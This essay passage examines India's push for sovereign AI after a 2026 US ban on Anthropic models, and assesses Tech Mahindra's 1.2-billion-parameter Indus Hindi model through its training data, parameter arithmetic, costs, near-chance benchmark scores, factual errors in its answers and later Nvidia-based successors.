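The other side got its best evidence on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, an American AI company, from giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. India was Anthropic's second-largest market. The day before the ban, TCS had announced a plan to train 50,000 employees on Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown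 just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, had warned of "technological colonisation" in a March interview with Business Today (2026). After the order, the investor Mohandas Pai called for a national AI fund of about $5 billion a year. Outlook Business reported that Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, said India "must find her own way ahead".

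The order proved that a foreign government can cut off Indian users overnight, but it is weaker evidence that India should pre-train its own models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout and that the company restored the other two within three weeks. No Indian model could have replaced them, least of all one with 1.2 billion parameters. A company worried about another ban could download an open model and run it on its own machines. Vembu himself recommended this, including with Chinese models. TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) made a similar point about open models and added that India's most advanced AI computing would still depend on foreign chips.

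Nilekani had not changed his mind by August. The Free Press Journal's *India Can Become Global AI Use-Case Capital, Not Just Chip Hub* (2026) reports that he told a policy forum that bigger models, computing power and data centres would eventually become commodities, and that the value would move to applications. This is hard to reconcile with his 2024 advice to spend $50 billion on computing. His argument also assumes that buyers can switch suppliers if one stops selling. Anthropic's Indian customers could have done that in June, but the obvious alternatives, OpenAI and Google, are subject to the same government.

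## What was built and whether it met the challenge

Tech Mahindra released a much smaller model than it had announced. Malhotra had planned 7 billion parameters, but the test version had 539 million and the released model about 1.2 billion.

A shortage of text probably explains the models' sizes. Larger models need more text, and Malhotra estimated that one with 7 billion parameters would need 100 billion tokens, or about 14 per parameter. Tech Mahindra said the test version's data came to 10 billion tokens, and Makers Lab pre-trained the released model on 22 billion. Both models had about 19 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 that many developers use as a rule of thumb. The model roughly doubled in size along with the data, so the team seems to have built the largest model its text would support.

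### Finding enough Hindi

Malhotra estimated in late 2023 that at most 2.8 billion tokens of Hindi were available, which was too low. *Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat* (Choudhury, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 65 billion tokens of Hindi from websites, news, books and Wikipedia. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) describes one of about 90 billion, drawn from public datasets and archived web pages. Tokenizers count differently and more Hindi has gone online since 2023, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than twentyfold.

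Malhotra may have meant clean text that his team already had. The Analytics India Magazine article that relayed his figure also reported that the team had gathered 1.2 terabytes of Hindi and dialect data. That much text would hold far more than 2.8 billion tokens unless most of it was duplicated or unusable.

The public appeal for voice samples did little to fill the gap. Malhotra counted 6,000 in late 2023, while Intel reported 150,000 online submissions in February 2025. The website may have kept collecting samples in between, or one count may be of recordings and the other of sentences. Even the larger number comes to only 3 million tokens, assuming 20 tokens per sample, or about one part in 7,000 of the pre-training data.

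Fieldwork was more promising, because a book holds much more text than a recording. Makers Lab's representatives collected old books and other texts, which the team digitised. Malhotra told Intel that few people knew a local dialect well enough to help translate it. The village elders who worried about giving away their language had reason to, because a text is hard to remove from a model that has learned from it.

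The team had planned to publish its cleaned data by the end of November 2023, which would have given something back to the villages. But *ProjectIndus*, the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share their work, lists only the model, its tokenizer and some fine-tuning material, not the pre-training text.

Most of the 22 billion tokens must have come from the web and from machine translation. The team tried three translation programs on part of the Pile, the English dataset, and chose AI4Bharat's IndicTrans2. Makers Lab did not say how much of the final data was translated. If Malhotra's 2.8 billion tokens had been all the original Hindi he could get, translations would make up almost nine-tenths. The true share is probably lower, since his team also scraped news sites and web archives. The share matters because a model trained on translations picks up the translator's mistakes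 and stiff phrasing.

Even the size of the cleaned dataset is uncertain. Makers Lab gives about 200 gigabytes, but Intel (2024), in a white paper written with three Tech Mahindra engineers, gave 100 gigabytes and called the dataset the world's largest for Hindi and its dialects. The larger figure is more believable. A Hindi character normally takes three bytes, so 200 gigabytes would give about three characters per token. 100 gigabytes would give about one and a half, which is very few for a tokenizer designed for Hindi.

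### Was it built from the ground up?

Makers Lab describes Indus as a "grounds up model" based on the GPT-2 design, with 22 layers, a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 32,300 tokens. The width is the number of values the network uses to represent each token. These figures are enough to work out the model's size.

Each layer of a GPT-2 model has two main parts. The attention part relates tokens to one another and uses four square grids of parameters, each 2,048 by 2,048. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately and uses as many parameters as eight such grids. The total is:

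- 12 × 2,048 × 2,048, or about 50.3 million parameters in each layer
- 22 × 50.3 million, or about 1,107 million in all the layers
- 32,300 × 2,048, or about 66 million in the table that stores a row of values for each token

This makes 1.173 billion parameters, plus a few million for smaller components. The total agrees with the label "indus_1.175B" in the model card's data on Hugging Face and with the size of the released file, which is 2.35 gigabytes, or 1.175 billion parameters at two bytes each.

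Makers Lab did not simply reuse GPT-2's weights, the parameter values set by training, because OpenAI never released a GPT-2 of Indus's size and the two models' tokenizers had different vocabularies. Only the company has described the training, but the details are consistent and give no sign that the weights came from another model.

The released model is tagged as GPT-2 on Hugging Face, but Analytics India Magazine had written in early 2024 that the team had turned to "the Falcon structure". Falcon is an open model from Abu Dhabi. The description may refer to the test version or to how the team prepared its data.

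Makers Lab borrowed the model's design and part of the English text it translated. It also used somebody else's translation program and six government-owned machines at C-DAC, each with eight Nvidia processors. None of this undermines Malhotra's claim to have built the model from the ground up, because Makers Lab did the training that gave the parameters their values, while the design determined only how they were arranged.

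### What it cost

There are three figures for the cost. Gurnani said in June 2024 that the company had spent less than $5 million. Two months later, Intel's white paper gave a budget of $150,000 and a team of 15. In February 2025, Intel's case study put the "total spend to date" at $400,000 and quoted Malhotra crediting Intel's support for part of the saving.

All three figures could be true, since "less than $5 million" covers the other two, but they can hardly include the same expenses. $150,000 would pay 15 people $10,000 each for about a year's work, leaving nothing for travel or computing. The budget probably excludes the salaries of staff Tech Mahindra already employed.

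It could have covered the cost of computing. Malhotra's figure of 48 processors for four to five days dates from early 2024, so he was probably describing the test version. The Press Information Bureau gives the global price of renting a graphics processor as $2.50 to $3 an hour. At that price, the run would have cost between $11,500 and $17,300. The computing needed for training grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so the released model needed nearly five times as much, which would have cost about $55,000 to $83,000. Failed runs would add to this, but a government centre may have charged less or nothing.

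The $400,000 includes spending after the launch, possibly on the next version too. Gurnani's figure might include salaries and equipment, or he might have chosen a safe upper limit. Even $5 million is only half the budget Altman said would not be enough to compete with OpenAI.

### The test results

Makers Lab published Indus's scores on several standard tests. All but one of those below are multiple-choice, so random guessing would get a quarter or half of the answers right.

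| Test | Language | Indus | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | English | 23.1% | 25% |
| HellaSwag: choosing how a passage continues | English | 25.0% | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge: harder school science | English | 22.7% | about 25% |
| Winogrande: working out whom or what a sentence refers to | English | 49.6% | 50% |
| GSM8K: school maths problems with written answers | English | 0% | about 0% |
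| ARC-Easy: easier school science | Hindi | about 36% | about 25% |
| ARC-Challenge: harder school science | Hindi | about 25% | about 25% |

Indus did clearly better than guessing only on the easier science questions in Hindi, where its margin of about 11 points was more than ten times the standard error. On the harder Hindi questions, it scored 24.7% by one marking method and 21.7% by the other.

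Makers Lab reports an overall English average of 20.1%, which includes a zero on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. The measure used there is very unlikely to come out at exactly zero, so the test probably failed to run and the average slightly understates the model's performance. Without TruthfulQA, the average is 24.1%.

A better defence of Indus is that most of these tests are in English. Makers Lab trained the model on Hindi and gave it a Hindi tokenizer, and a farmer asking about pesticides in Hindi doesn't need it to pass an American exam. Makers Lab also warned that Indus was not designed for "multiple Q&A", which probably means multiple-choice questions. But Makers Lab offers these scores as its evidence for the model's "competitive performance". If the English tests are irrelevant, the claim rests on two Hindi tests, and Indus did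 no better than guessing on one of them.

Malhotra told Intel that Indus was competitive on Indic Eval, a set of Hindi tests, despite having far fewer parameters than the models his team compared it with, and that it had "performed well" on ARC and HellaSwag. *Project Indus*, a company paper he wrote with several colleagues, claimed "top benchmarking results". The published HellaSwag score is exactly what guessing would produce. Unless he had unpublished results from a better version, he was wrong about HellaSwag, and "top" is wrong for all the benchmarks.

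His comparison with larger models has some basis. Choudhury and colleagues tested a dozen models in Hindi, though not Indus. On a Hindi version of ARC, two Indian models with 7 billion parameters, Airavata and Gajendra, scored 25.5% and 25.9%. Indus nearly matched these models, which are six times its size, but only because they also scored close to what guessing would produce. A Hindi model from Nvidia with 4 billion parameters scored 35.8%. The test settings differed from those Makers Lab used, so small differences in scores mean little.

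Small models trained from scratch can do better than Indus did. In *Paramanu* (2024), a fine-tuned Hindi model with 367 million parameters, less than a third as many as Indus, scored 30.2% on a Hindi ARC test. Fatimah and colleagues trained a 600-million-parameter Hindi model that beat multilingual models of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba. They had about four times as much Hindi text as Makers Lab, and their survey of earlier Hindi models does not mention Indus. Analytics India Magazine reported that Pragna-1B, an Indian model about as large as Indus that covers four languages, was trained on 150 billion tokens.

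No independent benchmark table from 2025 or 2026 that includes Indus has been found, so its rank among Hindi models is unknown. Other Indian models are often hard to rank too. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), Indian developers report results on different tests, none of which has become a common standard.

Indus's own answers are better evidence of what it can do. Intel's white paper measured only speed, but it printed nine of the model's replies to questions in Hindi. Most of the sentences are fluent, which is a real achievement for a model that started from random values. The facts are much worse:

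- Ashoka founded the Maurya dynasty and was born in the third century CE. (His grandfather founded it, and Ashoka was born about 300 BCE.)
- Akbar was the first Mughal emperor. (He was the third.)
- Jesus was born in Persia, spent 12 years in prison and lived for about 15,000 years.

The model answered "Pushkar district" instead of Rajasthan when asked which state holds the annual Pushkar fair. Tech Mahindra's engineers co-wrote the paper, so a critic is unlikely to have picked these examples to embarrass them. A model like this could draft or rephrase Hindi text, but a bank or a farmer would need to check its answers against another source before relying on them.

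### What came next

Within four months of launching the first Indus, Tech Mahindra had stopped relying on its own pre-training. Dhupar's *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers* announced in October 2024 that the company was developing Indus 2.0 from Nvidia's 4-billion-parameter Hindi model, using its own fine-tuning data.

It was a sensible choice. Nvidia had made its model by cutting down a larger multilingual one and training it further. Fatimah and colleagues put this training at 400 billion tokens, half of them Hindi, or about nine times Makers Lab's entire dataset. The Nvidia model also had the highest average score in the comparison by Choudhury and colleagues, just ahead of their own 10-billion-parameter model. But Indus 2.0 was adapted from a foreign company's model, something Malhotra had been proud of avoiding with the first version.

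The next model is harder to classify. On 20 February 2026, Tech Mahindra announced an education model with 8 billion parameters, according to *Tech Mahindra & NVIDIA Launch Hindi-First AI Education Model Under Project Indus*. It advertised the model as "An Indian LLM Built from Scratch getting transformed into an Education LLM". The phrase "built from scratch" seems to describe the 2024 model, which had 1.2 billion parameters, and doesn't explain how the team reached 8 billion. Developers can enlarge a trained model by adding layers, as Choudhury and colleagues did to expand one from 8 billion parameters to 10 billion, but a nearly sevenfold increase would be much more unusual.

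In its announcement, Tech Mahindra said it had used Nvidia's training software and generated half a billion synthetic tokens for languages with little data. It did not say whether the model started from existing weights, and it gave no test scores. At the ratio of tokens to parameters the team used for Indus, pre-training 8 billion parameters would take about 150 billion tokens. The company mentioned no dataset of that size, though it may have used other data besides the synthetic tokens.

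The 8-billion-parameter model probably started from another developer's weights, though Tech Mahindra has not confirmed this. A later Tech Mahindra article that Malhotra co-wrote, *Hybrid AI Architectures for Multilingual Education*, adds to the evidence. It describes the February announcement as an "ambition" to expand Indus using "advanced model adaptation techniques". It then reports an experiment in which the team fine-tuned a different Nvidia model, the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, on 112,000 educational records (about 58 million tokens) in just under 13 hours.

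The experiment also suggests that collecting language data was the most valuable part of Malhotra's work. The fine-tuned model reasoned well about school science in most languages, but in those with little training data it mixed scripts or switched to a neighbouring language. The article concludes that better language data would help more than a larger model. Makers Lab's teams had been collecting such data in villages since 2023, and it is useful whichever model the company starts from.

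### Did Indus meet the challenge?

Indus fell far short of the challenge that Altman actually set, which was to compete with OpenAI at training foundation models on about $10 million. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered almost four-fifths of MILU's Hindi exam questions correctly, while Indus did no better than chance on harder school science questions. Tech Mahindra spent less than $10 million and did not really try to compete, so its result is only weak evidence that Altman was right, and no evidence that he was wrong.

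Indus disproves the claim that India could not build a foundation model, if the term covers any model that is pre-trained on broad text and can be adapted. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model is a far more convincing example, though it came almost two years later.

Indus is most relevant to the question of whether a small team can build a foundation model from scratch. About 15 people built one, apparently for a few hundred thousand dollars beyond their salaries. They had help that a startup would lack, including a multinational employer, a state computing centre and colleagues they could ask for recordings. Even so, the team was small, and its work contradicts Altman's remarks if they are taken to mean that no small team could build such a model.

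The usefulness of Indus is more doubtful. It writes readable Hindi, and Tech Mahindra says customers use it. But developers are supposed to be able to build on a foundation model, and Tech Mahindra chose an Nvidia model as the base for Indus 2.0 rather than the original Indus.
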